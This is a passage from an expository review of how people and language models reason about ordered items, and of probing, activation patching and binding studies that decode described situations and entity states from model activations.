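Russin and colleagues then tested 22 open language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The familiar orders were real ones, such as countries ranked by population, and the prompt contained no premises. For the new orders, the prompt listed ten comparisons between the heights of 11 people, in scrambled order, and then asked whether one person was taller than another. The models first had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The main comparison excludes four models because they did no better than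 chance on the familiar orders. Of the other 18, 15 became more accurate on familiar orders and less accurate on new ones as the two items got farther apart in the order.

The reverse distance effect is weaker evidence of chaining than it seems, because the prompt already contains the answer at distance 1. A model that copied the stated comparisons and guessed the rest would score 100% at distance 1 and 50% at every other distance. Russin and colleagues measured the effect by fitting a straight line through all six distances, so they would count this pattern as a reverse distance effect even though the model inferred nothing.

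Written reasoning gives better evidence. The researchers let the models write up to 1,024 tokens and recorded how many they needed to reach 90% of their best accuracy. Of the 19 models for which they could estimate this, 18 needed more tokens for new orders than for familiar ones, and the number of tokens grew with distance. A model that could only copy would never become reliable at the larger distances, however much it wrote.

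### When the premises contradict what is known

People and language models often already know something about the items in a problem, so Russin and colleagues gave them premises about familiar things. The premises put these things in their real order (congruent), the opposite order (reversed) or a mixed-up order (shuffled).

Ninety-nine people answered questions about the weights of nine animals, using eight statements shown on the screen. The statements were all true for 49 people and followed a shuffled order for the other 50. People given true statements typically answered in about 2 seconds and did better when the animals were further apart in the order, as if they hardly needed to read. People given shuffled statements typically took about 10 seconds, and they became slower and less accurate as the distance between the animals grew. Those who said they had rarely or never relied on real-world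 knowledge slowed the most, by about 15% for each additional step of distance.

However, accuracy in the shuffled condition only loosely fits the prediction for chaining. When the statements contradicted the real order, people judged 76% of neighbouring pairs correctly, and between 56% and 61% of pairs at every greater distance. So almost all of the drop came as soon as they had to combine two statements. The response times are better evidence that people worked through the statements one after another.

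The language models showed a similar conflict, even though the prompt told them to use only the comparisons given. When they answered immediately, they were more accurate with congruent premises than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. Liu and colleagues had found the same advantage, with accuracy for random strings such as "3x0Bn" falling between the two. Writing helped the models overcome prior knowledge, and in 98 of the 110 combinations their accuracy with reversed premises rose as they wrote more.

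Outside knowledge could still enter the written reasoning, as it does in syllogisms. In one problem with reversed premises about US states, Qwen2.5-32B built two correct chains, then connected them with the claim that Texas has more people than Kansas. That claim is true but was not among the premises, and the model got the answer wrong.

### Disabling one ability at a time

If stored orders and premises in the prompt depend on different parts of a network, it should be possible to impair the network's use of one without impairing its use of the other. Russin and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

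Their first intervention targeted stored orders. At each layer, they looked for a direction in the activations along which countries, cities or states line up by population. An item's place along this "rank direction" is a single number, which they erased wherever the item appeared, in the prompt and in the model's own writing. They left the rest of the activations unchanged. The second intervention targeted the use of premises. They ablated the 32 attention heads, out of the model's 4,096, that attended most to the relevant premises while the model was writing down an inference.

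| Intervention | Familiar orders, no premises | Premises in the prompt, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the rank direction | Worse | No clear damage |
| Ablating 32 heads that read premises | Little change | Worse |

Psychologists call this a double dissociation. It held for all three subjects, while erasing a random direction or ablating random heads had little effect.

The result is good evidence that the model does not need the stored order to reason from premises, but it doesn't show that the model reasons by applying a rule. Building a layout from the premises also requires reading them, so ablating the heads that read them should do as much damage to a model that builds a layout as to one that applies a rule. Those heads could hardly matter for the familiar orders, because that test had no premises to read.

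It is also unclear how the rank direction works. In small networks that the researchers trained themselves, inverting the direction reversed the answers, as one would expect if the networks compared items by their positions on a line. In Qwen3-32B, inverting it lowered accuracy but did not reverse the order. The model's answers depend on this direction, but it may be only part of how the model represents the order.

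### When it pays to store an order

Russin and colleagues explain the choice between the strategies by what each one costs. Suppose a learner faces Q questions about D different orders. Learning an order costs c_L, and one comparison or one step along a chain costs c_I. If the average distance in the questions is m, the total costs are:

- Storing the orders: c_L × D + c_I × Q
- Chaining: c_I × Q × m

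Storing therefore works better when the same few orders keep coming up, like the sizes of common animals, while chaining works better when the order keeps changing. Similarly, an algebra student shouldn't memorise the value of x, because it will be different in the next problem.

To test this, the researchers trained small transformers (the type of network used in language models) on 100 orders of the same items. A token at the start of each problem indicated which order applied. When a few orders made up most of the training, the networks did well from memory but badly with new orders in the prompt. When all 100 were equally common, the opposite happened. Across a fairly wide range between these extremes, the same network could do both. Networks that saw a single order throughout training never learned to follow premises that contradicted it, even though they had practised writing out the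 steps.

Conflict between orders affected forgetting more than the number of orders did. After further training, networks forgot an order faster if they also had to learn different orders of the same items than if they had to learn the same number of orders of other items.

The two strategies may also compete during learning. In 2006, Michael Frank and colleagues gave people midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory, before they learned an order. These people later did better on pairs they had not studied, although each group had only 11 people. When Russin and colleagues ablated the premise-reading heads of small networks during training, the networks also did better on unstudied pairs. Ablating random heads produced some of the same benefit for pairs in the middle of the order, so the comparison with the drug is loose.

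### Small networks that form a line

A network can learn to represent an order as a line without being trained on every pair. Singh trained one-layer transformers only on neighbouring pairs, in orders of 10, 15 or 20 items, and tested them on the other pairs. As the networks learned to answer these, their embeddings of the items (the numbers that represent each item internally) arranged themselves roughly along a line. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's position on the line and its true rank was 0.96. The networks' confidence grew with the distance between items, even when all their answers were right.

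Singh offers a proof of why this happens. Give each item a score s, and require each score to exceed the previous one by at least some margin γ. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, so suppose that among all the solutions the network finds the one with the smallest sum of squared scores. In that solution every gap is exactly γ and the scores are centred on zero. With seven people and γ = 1, the scores are:

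```
Ada    Ben    Cleo    Dan    Eve    Finn    Gia
 3      2      1       0     −1     −2      −3
```

Ben and Finn end up 4 apart although no training example compared them. Distant pairs are easy to compare because the small gaps between neighbours add up.

Unlike this ideal, the trained networks spaced items further apart near the ends. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour, but the proof already allows for that and still gives equal gaps, so there must be another reason. Singh measured the line when accuracy was highest. With more training, the line became less straight and accuracy fell. The language model Qwen2.5-1.5B had looser versions of the line for digits and for words of size, and a weaker one for the months, which form a cycle. Singh did not intervene on any of these lines, so we don't know whether the networks use them.

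These orders were all stored in the weights. For the dispute about mental models, we need to know whether a network can arrange items in a line from premises it has just read. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two-layer transformers, using orders of seven handwritten characters.

| Training | Pairs that no premise compares | Distance effect |
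|---|---|---|
| One fixed order, neighbouring pairs only | Answered above chance | Ordinary |
| A new order in each prompt, questions about neighbours only | At chance unless the pair included an end item | None |
| A new order in each prompt, questions about all pairs | Answered correctly | None |
| Linear regression, no orders at all | Answered above chance | Ordinary |

The network in the second row had learned to find the matching premise and copy its answer. The network in the last row was first trained on linear regression, which means finding the weights that turn inputs into outputs from examples of both. It then received an order problem with new premises and, without further training, could compare items that no premise had compared. Regression suits such problems because it can assign each item a number, and any set of numbers has an order. The network's activations also arranged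 pairs of items by how far apart they were in the order.

Geerts and colleagues therefore found a counterexample to the idea that new premises always lead to chaining. Their tests included the ends of the order, however, which complicates the result. An item that is always the taller one in the premises must be at the top, and a model can notice this without placing the items on a line. In an order of seven, every pair at distance 5 or 6 includes an end item, but only two of the six neighbouring pairs do. So a model that did well only on pairs with an end item would appear to show an ordinary distance effect. The arrangement of the activations suggests that the model did more than recognise the end items.

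Geerts and colleagues also told seven large language models to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle. The models could only answer yes or no. The number line helped more than the circle in all but the smallest model, mostly when the premises contradicted real-world knowledge or were unrelated to it. The models may have arranged the items on a line as instructed. But mentioning a number line could also indicate that the relation is transitive, which would help a model apply a rule.

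### Conflicting results in language models

Russin and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier studies, one by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues in *Position* and one by Wu and Deng, had found an ordinary distance effect in language models given the premises in the prompt. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in large problems, but these involved networks of friends rather than an order. Most models did well at any distance when the network had only ten people, but in larger networks they were reliable only up to about six steps.

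Items at the ends of the order may explain part of the disagreement. Russin and colleagues noticed that some language models did much better on pairs near the ends, so they used 11 items and asked only about the middle seven.

### A layout built for one question

The "geometric" strategy uses an order that training has stored in the weights. It therefore relies on a world model, not on a mental model built from the premises at hand. So the results for familiar orders don't show that people or language models reason with mental models, and testing whether they do requires the new orders.

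The reverse distance effect in new orders counts against one kind of mental model, in which the reasoner first places all the items in a layout and then compares two of them. Such a layout should give an ordinary distance effect. Russin and colleagues had predicted that reasoners would not use this method, because with nine items it requires reading eight premises and then making a comparison, while chaining needs only as many steps as the distance between the two items.

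That argument depends on how many questions there are. In their problems with nine items, the average distance was 3.5, so chaining takes an average of 3.5 steps per question. Building the complete layout takes 8 steps, and each question then takes one more. A single question therefore takes 9 steps with the layout and 3.5 with chaining, while four questions about the same order take 12 steps with the layout and 14 with chaining. Anyone who expects several questions is better off building the layout, if they can remember it.

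A reasoner could also build only part of the layout. To compare Ben with Finn, you could imagine Ben, put Cleo next to him, then Dan, then Eve, and stop when Finn is in place:

```
Ben    Cleo    Dan    Eve    Finn
```

This procedure uses the same four premises as the chain, in the same order, so it should also take longer and fail more often as the items get farther apart. Researchers can't use response times, accuracy or the number of tokens to tell the two procedures apart.

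The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. In one problem, Qwen3-32B had to compare Oklahoma with Illinois. It wrote a string of states, from Oklahoma through Alabama, Indiana and New Jersey to Illinois, and concluded that Oklahoma was larger. The string could equally be a written layout of the states in order or shorthand for a series of inferences.

Chaining also doesn't always produce a reverse effect. Russin and colleagues trained some small networks to write down each new conclusion (Ben is taller than Dan, Ben is taller than Eve) instead of copying the premises. These networks needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs than for close ones, perhaps because they found a shortcut.

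### Asking a second question

A better experiment would ask an unexpected second question. Someone who compared Ben with Finn by building part of the layout has also placed Cleo and Eve, and can read off that Cleo is taller. Someone who chained from Ben has only conclusions about Ben, and must go back to the premises to compare Cleo with Eve. After the first answer, the experimenter could hide the premises from people, or block a language model's attention to the premises and to any reasoning it had written. If the model built a layout, it should still be able to answer the second question, and more distant pairs should be easier. If it chained, it should have to guess, unless it has stored the premises elsewhere, in which case distant pairs should again be harder.

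The first question is whether the model merges the premises at all. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that language models find stated facts by order of mention, using an internal address for each fact that is the same across texts. This suggests that models store the premises separately, as a list, although a model could also hold a merged order. When the premises are scrambled, a linear probe could test whether the activations for Cleo and Eve reflect their heights or only where they appear in the text.

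If a probe did find Cleo's and Eve's heights, the next step would be to swap them inside the network without changing the prompt. A model that reads answers off a layout should then behave as if the order were Ada, Ben, Eve, Dan, Cleo, Finn, Gia. It should say that Eve is taller than Dan and Dan is taller than Cleo, contradicting two premises that are still in the prompt. A model that instead chains the premises should answer as before.

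## Decoding described situations from a model's activations

To swap Cleo's and Eve's heights inside a network, researchers first have to find where its activations encode them, usually with linear probes. A probe can also detect what a network has worked out before anyone asks a question. This can help distinguish the two accounts, because a reasoner who relies on a situation model builds it while reading, whereas one who applies rules can wait for the question.

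### How a probe study works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model keeps track of a jar that people move between boxes. They would proceed like this:

1. Generate thousands of short stories with a program that also records where the jar is after each sentence.
2. Run the stories through the language model without changing its weights, and save the activations at one layer and one token, such as the full stop that ends each sentence.
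3. Label each set of activations with the jar's true place at that point.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the activations.
5. Test the classifier on new stories.

A linear probe calculates a score for each box and picks the box with the highest one. If the activations are the numbers h₁, h₂, … hₙ, then

score(Box 2) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The probe has a separate set of weights w for each box, learned in training, and can only compute weighted sums of the activations. If it predicts the jar's location correctly in new stories, the activations must contain that location in a fairly direct form, or contain something that correlates with it in these stories.

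As in the boxes task, a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, because a probe that finds only the jar's first box will be right whenever the jar hasn't moved. Researchers therefore compare the probe's accuracy with that of assuming nothing changed, or of always choosing the most common state. Some also test the probe on a network with random weights, whose activations still depend on the words but reflect no learning.

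### Beakers and chests

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) applied this method to BART and T5, two early language models. Some of the texts came from Alchemy, a dataset of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in seven beakers. Others came from TextWorld, a program that generates text games in which a player explores rooms, opens chests and picks things up.

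The definitions come from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics. A situation specifies every property and relation of every entity. A text is usually consistent with several situations, which together make up its information state. A proposition is true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. The TextWorld probe classified propositions using these three labels.

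Information states resemble the sets of possibilities in Johnson-Laird's theory, but the labels don't record how propositions depend on each other. Suppose either the key is in the chest and the apple is on the table, or the apple is in the chest and the key is on the table. All four propositions are labeled unknown, and the labels don't record that the key and the apple can't both be in the chest. So even a perfect score would not show that the network represents the two possibilities separately.

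In Alchemy, the probe of T5 gave the correct contents of 75.5% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed and 64.9% for a probe of a random network. The T5 probe got all seven beakers right only 14.3% of the time. In TextWorld, it was right about 96.9% of entities and pairs of entities, compared with 81.8% for always choosing the most common state.

A beaker's final contents were easiest to decode from the activations for its description at the start of the text, especially those for the colour word. This is possible because BART and T5 process the whole input at once, so later instructions can affect the activations of earlier words. Most of today's chatbots process text from left to right, so later words can't change the activations of earlier ones.

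Li and colleagues also tried activation patching. They took two texts that begin the same way, but someone drains the first beaker in one and the second beaker in the other. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75.4% of the instructions that T5 generated after the patch were compatible with both being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

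Kim and Schuster reanalysed the Alchemy results. In 62.7% of the cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had been emptied, so an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" gave the answer whatever the beaker held before. The probe was right in 86.8% of these two groups combined but in only 3.1% of the remaining cases. Almost all of its advantage over assuming no change therefore came from emptied beakers.

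The patching experiment has a similar weakness. Every edit copied the effect of a "drain" instruction, so the experiment may show only that the word "drain" alters the model's activations for a beaker's description. In TextWorld, some facts never changed (the chest of drawers was always in the bedroom), and Kim and Schuster calculated that always giving the most common answer would be right 88.5% of the time.

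The hard cases also require arithmetic and the knowledge that red and green liquids make brown, so the 3.1% doesn't prove that the models had no information about where the liquids went. But BART and T5 probably did miss part of the state. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, a 2022 thesis, found that training a language model on the true states as well as the text improved its predictions of both.

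### Boards, streets and orbits

Games are convenient for probing because the rules determine the state exactly. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in Othello, a game played on a 64-square board. The network never received a board, but a probe could recover the board from its activations. When the researchers changed a piece on this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. As Drożdż and Heilbron note, its predictions were good even for positions that no real game could reach. Changing one piece can make several moves legal or illegal, so the change in predictions is good evidence that the network used the internal board.

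In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a probe can succeed even when the network has a poor grasp of the domain. They trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Nearly every next direction the networks predicted was legal, and linear probes could usually tell which intersection a route had reached.

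The researchers then compared different routes to the same intersection that were headed for the same destination. Anyone with a map would know that the same continuations are possible after each route. The researchers also tested detours by replacing each turn, with 10% probability, with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Same continuations after two routes to one place | Valid trips with detours |
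|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The score in the third column is strict, because the network fails if it accepts even one continuation after only one of the routes. But the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes also had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map. The same network still handled detours well, so a flawed map can be good enough for many purposes.

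The current intersection is specific to one trip, just as the contents of a box are specific to one story, while the street map is a world model. The current intersection could be decoded from these networks' activations, but the networks had no coherent street map, and two of them failed to navigate after a few unexpected turns.

A similar test gave large language models descriptions of three people sitting in three seats, with statements such as "A is in seat 1" narrowing down who sits where. "A is in seat 1; B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3; B is in seat 2" imply the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after both. A model with either a correct layout of the seats or valid rules would pass this consistency test. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the arrangement, but it passed the consistency test only 21% of the time. The best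 of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, passed 53% of the time. These models are several generations old, but their results show that a model can solve fully specified puzzles without a consistent representation of the seats.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks apply what they have learned to a new task. The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then gave it a little training in predicting the force on a planet. This would have been easy for a network that had learned Newton's law, but the forces this one predicted fitted no sensible law, and the closest match varied with the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes what such networks learn to their inductive biases, the kinds of solution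 a network tends to find from limited data. The failure may therefore not apply to every transformer.

Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks learning new tasks tended to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal moves, even if the pieces differed. So a network can rely on something simpler than the board in a new task, even when the board can be decoded from its activations. When several descriptions of the state are decodable, an ordinary probe can't show which of them the network uses.

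A failed probe can also mislead. Results for Othello depend on whether the probe is trained to classify pieces by color or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. The two descriptions contain the same information once you know whose turn it is, but a linear probe may decode one much more easily than the other.

### Which country belongs to whom

The beaker probes decoded the answer to one preset question at a time. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to recover everything stated in a short text. Each text gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, six facts in all.

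One set of probes detects the names, countries, occupations and foods. But detecting "Greg", "Laura", "Italy" and "Peru" doesn't show who lives where, which is the problem of binding. The researchers found that an activation has one component for the word itself and another for what it belongs with. If Greg lives in Italy, the binding components of "Greg" and "Italy" are similar. These components occupy about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions of the activations in Tulu 2, the 13-billion-parameter model they studied. To decode a fact, they match each country, occupation or food to the name with the most similar binding component.

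The probes were trained on template sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy" and tested on short stories and Spanish translations. All six decoded facts were right for 97% of new template texts, 55% of the stories and 26% of the translations. Even when the full set was not right, most of the facts usually were. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of facts in both the decoded and true sets divided by the number in at least one of them, was 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the translations. Asking Tulu 2 directly gave 0.98 and 0.78.

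An intervention confirmed that the model uses the binding components. In texts about three people, Feng and colleagues swapped the components of two names. Tulu 2 then gave each of those two people the other's country and still answered correctly about the third. However, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, so the decoding method may be too imprecise for texts about more than two people.

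Decoded facts can also differ from the model's answers. When the prompt began with an instruction to always answer the opposite, Tulu 2's answers gave all six facts correctly for only 7% of the template texts, but the probes still succeeded on 98%. This is not very surprising, because a model needs the right answer to give the opposite one. A better test used a version of the model trained to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. None of its answers matched the facts, but the overlap between the decoded and true facts was still 0.68. For questions about gender, stereotypes affected the decoded facts too, though less than they affected the answers.

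A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has misrepresented the text. But the text had stated all the decoded facts. In Kintsch's terms, they could belong to the textbase, which holds the stated propositions, and a reader can have a textbase without a situation model.

### The state after every sentence

Researchers can test for unstated facts using stories in which people carry things around. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is in the garden too, although the sentence about her walk doesn't mention the football. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to recover the location of every object after every sentence of such stories.

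The stories come from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks, and each involves four people, three objects and six rooms. A program recorded where each person and object was and who held each object. Liu ran the stories through Qwen2.5-7B and saved the activations from one middle layer at the end of each sentence. He trained the decoders on 2,800 stories and tested them on 1,200 others.

Predicting the objects' locations directly worked poorly. A linear probe given one sentence's activations at a time was right 42.0% of the time, and the best direct decoder, given the whole story's activations together, reached 77.5%. Liu therefore used one decoder to predict where the people are and another to predict who holds what. A fixed rule then combines the predictions by placing each object where its holder is, or leaving it where it was if nobody holds it.

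The table compares decoders that use this rule. The first three use the same small neural network, which reads the activations of one sentence at a time, but they differ in how they connect one sentence's state to the next.

| How the decoder connects sentences | Object locations correct | Whole stories correct |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| By a fixed tendency for states to persist | 67.4% | 3.5% |
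| By a tendency to persist or change that depends on the sentence | 98.1% | 82.8% |
| By reading the whole story's activations in both directions | 99.6% | 92.3% |

These decoders could not recover the whole state from one sentence's activations. When the small network handled each sentence separately, it placed people correctly only 50.9% of the time and identified holders 74.6% of the time. These figures rose to 98.7% and 99.4% when the decoder could use each sentence to update parts of the state and carry the rest forward. Even without access to later sentences, it got 97.3% of object locations right.

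The activations after "Mary went to the garden" may thus make Mary's move easy to decode, but not where John went five sentences earlier. The decoder itself can store John's location. Similarly, on the boxes task, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that probes at the final token could decode the contents of the box being asked about, but not of all the boxes. Neither result shows that the rest of the state is missing from the network. John's location might remain in the activations of the sentence about him, where attention heads can retrieve it when needed.

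In a control experiment in the same study, Liu replaced the activations with the input embeddings of the current sentence, the numbers that represent its words before the network processes them. The third decoder in the table then got 98.5% of object locations right, slightly more than the 98.1% it got from the activations. The embeddings contain no information about earlier sentences, so the decoder must have tracked the objects itself. It had also received the rule that objects move with their holders, which is the inference one would want to find in the language model.

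The decoder also reached between 97.2% and 98.7% accuracy with four other language models. It did about as well with the smallest, which has 0.5 billion parameters, as with the 7-billion-parameter model. If the accuracy measured how well these models keep track of a story, we would expect larger differences. A decoder that needs only the words of each sentence should do about equally well with all of them.

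### A stored sentence or part of a layout

Even when a probe is simple and the network uses what the probe finds, the format of that information remains unknown. "The jar is in Box 2" could be one proposition in a list, ready for a rule to use, or it could follow from a representation in which the jar has a place among the boxes. The probe gives the same output in both cases because the researchers chose its labels in advance. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that such probes can't discover propositions that nobody thought to test for. It credits Feng and colleagues with partly overcoming this by assembling propositions from their components, but their method still outputs a list of propositions.

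One way to test for the structure of a situation is to see whether unstated relations become available together. Suppose a text first places the knife left of the plate and the cup left of the spoon. The next sentence places the plate left of the cup, which joins the two pairs:

```
knife    plate    cup    spoon
```

That sentence determines three relations that the text never states: the knife is left of the cup, the knife is left of the spoon, and the plate is left of the spoon. If the network has put the objects in a layout, a probe should be able to decode all three before the network receives a question. If it has only stored the three sentences, the probe should fail until a question prompts the network to combine them. The researchers would have to train the probe only on stated relations and test it on unstated ones, so that the probe could not learn to make the inferences itself.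 They should also run Liu's control with input embeddings.

Another test changes one fact and checks whether related facts change with it. Suppose the jar and the rope are in Box 2, Box 2 is in the kitchen, and the researchers edit the activations to place Box 2 in the garden. If the representation is connected, the jar and the rope should move to the garden too, while the contents of the other boxes stay where they were. The researchers would need to probe for the jar's new location before anyone asks about it, because a network that stores separate propositions could also answer correctly by combining "the jar is in Box 2" with "Box 2 is in the garden" when asked.

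None of these studies of described situations has run either test in full. Li and colleagues decoded some unstated consequences in TextWorld, but they didn't separate them from facts that are nearly always true, and their edit emptied only one beaker. Feng and colleagues swapped where people lived, but their texts gave each person only one attribute. Repeating the swap with three attributes per person would show whether a person's country, occupation and food all move together. The Othello experiment comes closest, because changing one piece altered the set of legal moves, but that network had learned only one game and was given no description to understand.

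A network could also pass both tests by applying every rule it can as it reads, like Van der Henst's thorough rule user. To distinguish this from using a layout, researchers could lengthen the row of objects and check at which layer each unstated relation becomes decodable. If the network derives relations one step at a time, those between distant objects should appear in later layers than those between close ones. If it uses a layout, they should all appear at about the same layer, once it has placed the last object.

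## How language models link entities to their states

Probes alone can't show how a network retrieves a fact or whether the network uses that fact, so researchers also intervene on the activations. Many of these experiments concern binding, because a network that represents an apple, a watch and two boxes still has to link each object to its box.

### Markers that link pairs

Feng and colleagues, who decoded people's countries by matching binding components, built on an earlier study. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters short texts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the network adds matching markers to the activations of a person and a country that belong together:

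```
activation at "Bob"      = content of "Bob"      + name marker 2
activation at "Thailand" = content of "Thailand" + country marker 2
```

To answer a question about Bob, the network would then look for the country whose marker matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second markers by averaging over 500 texts, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. This let them swap the markers without changing the names or countries themselves. When they swapped the markers on the countries, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the markers on the names had the same effect. Swapping both pairs restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between name and country markers matters. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

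The markers don't just record where a word stands in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the network's position information so that the two names swapped places, the answers hardly changed. Markers from one task also worked in others. In texts about three people and their countries, markers taken from three other tasks, including one about coloured shapes, gave between 71% and 87% accuracy. The task's own markers gave 88%, and guessing gives 33%. Markers from a fourth task, about people's biographies, gave only 47%, and in one question-answering task the network bound items in a different way.

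Both accounts of reasoning require binding, so the markers fit either one.

### Following the apple

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, uses such links to answer a question. Their texts put one object in each of seven boxes and changed nothing afterwards. Suppose that a text includes "The apple is in Box 1" and ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. Four groups of attention heads produce the answer:

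1. At the first "1", heads in the early layers collect information about the clause, including where the apple comes in the order of objects.
2. At the second "1", heads in the middle layers find the first "1" and copy this order marker.
3. At the final "the", other heads fetch the marker from the second "1".
4. Heads in later layers, also at "the", use the marker to find the word "apple" and make it the most likely next word.

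Steps 2 and 3 pass on a marker of the object's place in the order, not the object itself. If an experimenter replaced that marker with the one for the third object, the model would name whichever object was third.

To test whether these heads were enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average. With only the remaining 72 heads working normally, the model answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the whole network. With random sets of 72 heads, it answered none correctly. Further training on arithmetic raised the whole network's accuracy to 82%, and accuracy with only the original 72 heads rose to 72% or 73%. So the extra training seems mostly to have improved an existing procedure rather than created a new one.

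### Lookbacks

Some of the same researchers later found that language models use a similar procedure, which they call a lookback, when processing stories about what people believe (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*). The network makes two copies of a marker. One copy, the address, stays beside the payload, which is information the network may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the place in the text where the network needs that information. An attention head there matches the pointer to the address and fetches the payload. A cloakroom ticket works similarly, with one half on the coat and the other kept by its owner.

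In one story, Bob fills a container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model outputs "coffee". In a second story, Carla appears first and her drink is tea. The researchers copied the final token's activations from the second story into the first, one layer at a time. The model they studied most closely, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, has 80 layers.

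| Layers copied | Answer after copying | What the activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | A pointer to the first drink |
| After 56 | Tea | The drink itself |

"Beer" is the more informative result because Carla has no beer in either story, so the copied activations can't have contained her drink. They must have contained something like "the first drink", which is tea in the second story but beer in the first. Prakash and colleagues predicted this answer, and few other explanations would predict it.

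The researchers used 80 stories for which the model had answered the questions correctly, so the experiment shows how the procedure works when it succeeds. They also report results from two other models, with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, a further lookback makes information about Carla available for questions about Bob. Because each story had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what this lookback retrieves.

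### Three ways to find an item

Order markers work well for two or three pairs but less well for long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, mostly on lists of 20 groups of items. They designed pairs of texts in which different ways of finding an item lead to different answers. In one pair, each text lists what four people love and then asks about one of them:

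| Place in the list | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: ale | Joe: ale |
| 2 | Joe: jam | Ann: pie |
| 3 | Pete: pie | Pete: jam |
| 4 | Tim: tea | Tim: tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They then took the activations from the end of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied them into the first. If these activations encode "the second item", the model should now output "jam". If they encode "whatever goes with Ann", it should output "ale", which Ann loves in the first text. If they point directly to the word "pie", it should output "pie".

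The networks used all three methods. The order marker almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there were items close to the marked position, which suggests that the marker is imprecise. The other two methods are more precise, and the networks rely on them more in the middle of the list.

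Direct pointers solve a problem for networks that read from left to right. When the network reads "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet reached "tea", so it can't store "tea" with his name. To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs another way to get from "tea" to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three methods in a formula that gives each item i a score:

score(i) = broad peak around the marked position + bonus if i goes with the name in the question + bonus if i is the item pointed to

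In a test on the smallest Gemma 2 model, probabilities based on these scores closely matched the model's own, with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The broad peak alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in a group the question was about. A marker that picked out a single position scored only 0.44 on average, worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50).

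The blurred markers follow the order in which a text mentions entities. If it mentions the tallest person first and the shortest second, their markers are neighbours although their heights are at opposite ends. The markers resemble the blurred positions on a line that would explain why people find distant items easier to compare, but finding them is no evidence of a layout of the situation.

### Putting something into a box

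None of these texts about boxes and drinks changes what a container holds after the first description of its contents. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues added instructions to put, remove and move objects. They worked mainly with CodeLlama, which has 13 billion parameters, and repeated some experiments with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a small Gemma model. A short version of their task might look like this:

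- The apple is in Box 1, the coin is in Box 2 and the lamp is in Box 3.
- Put the watch into Box 1.
- Remove the coin from Box 2.
- Box 1 contains the

Tang and colleagues tested whether the network updates a record of every box as it processes the text or collects the relevant information once the question names Box 1. They trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the". They trained one set to predict which box, if any, each object was in, and another to predict only whether each object was in the box named in the question.

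For objects mentioned in the text, probe accuracy stayed below 0.3 on all the boxes (chance is about 0.12) but reached nearly 0.9 on the box in question (chance is about 0.5). A third set of probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned. So at the end of the text, the activations contain a list of objects and an estimate of what is in one box, but little about what the other boxes hold.

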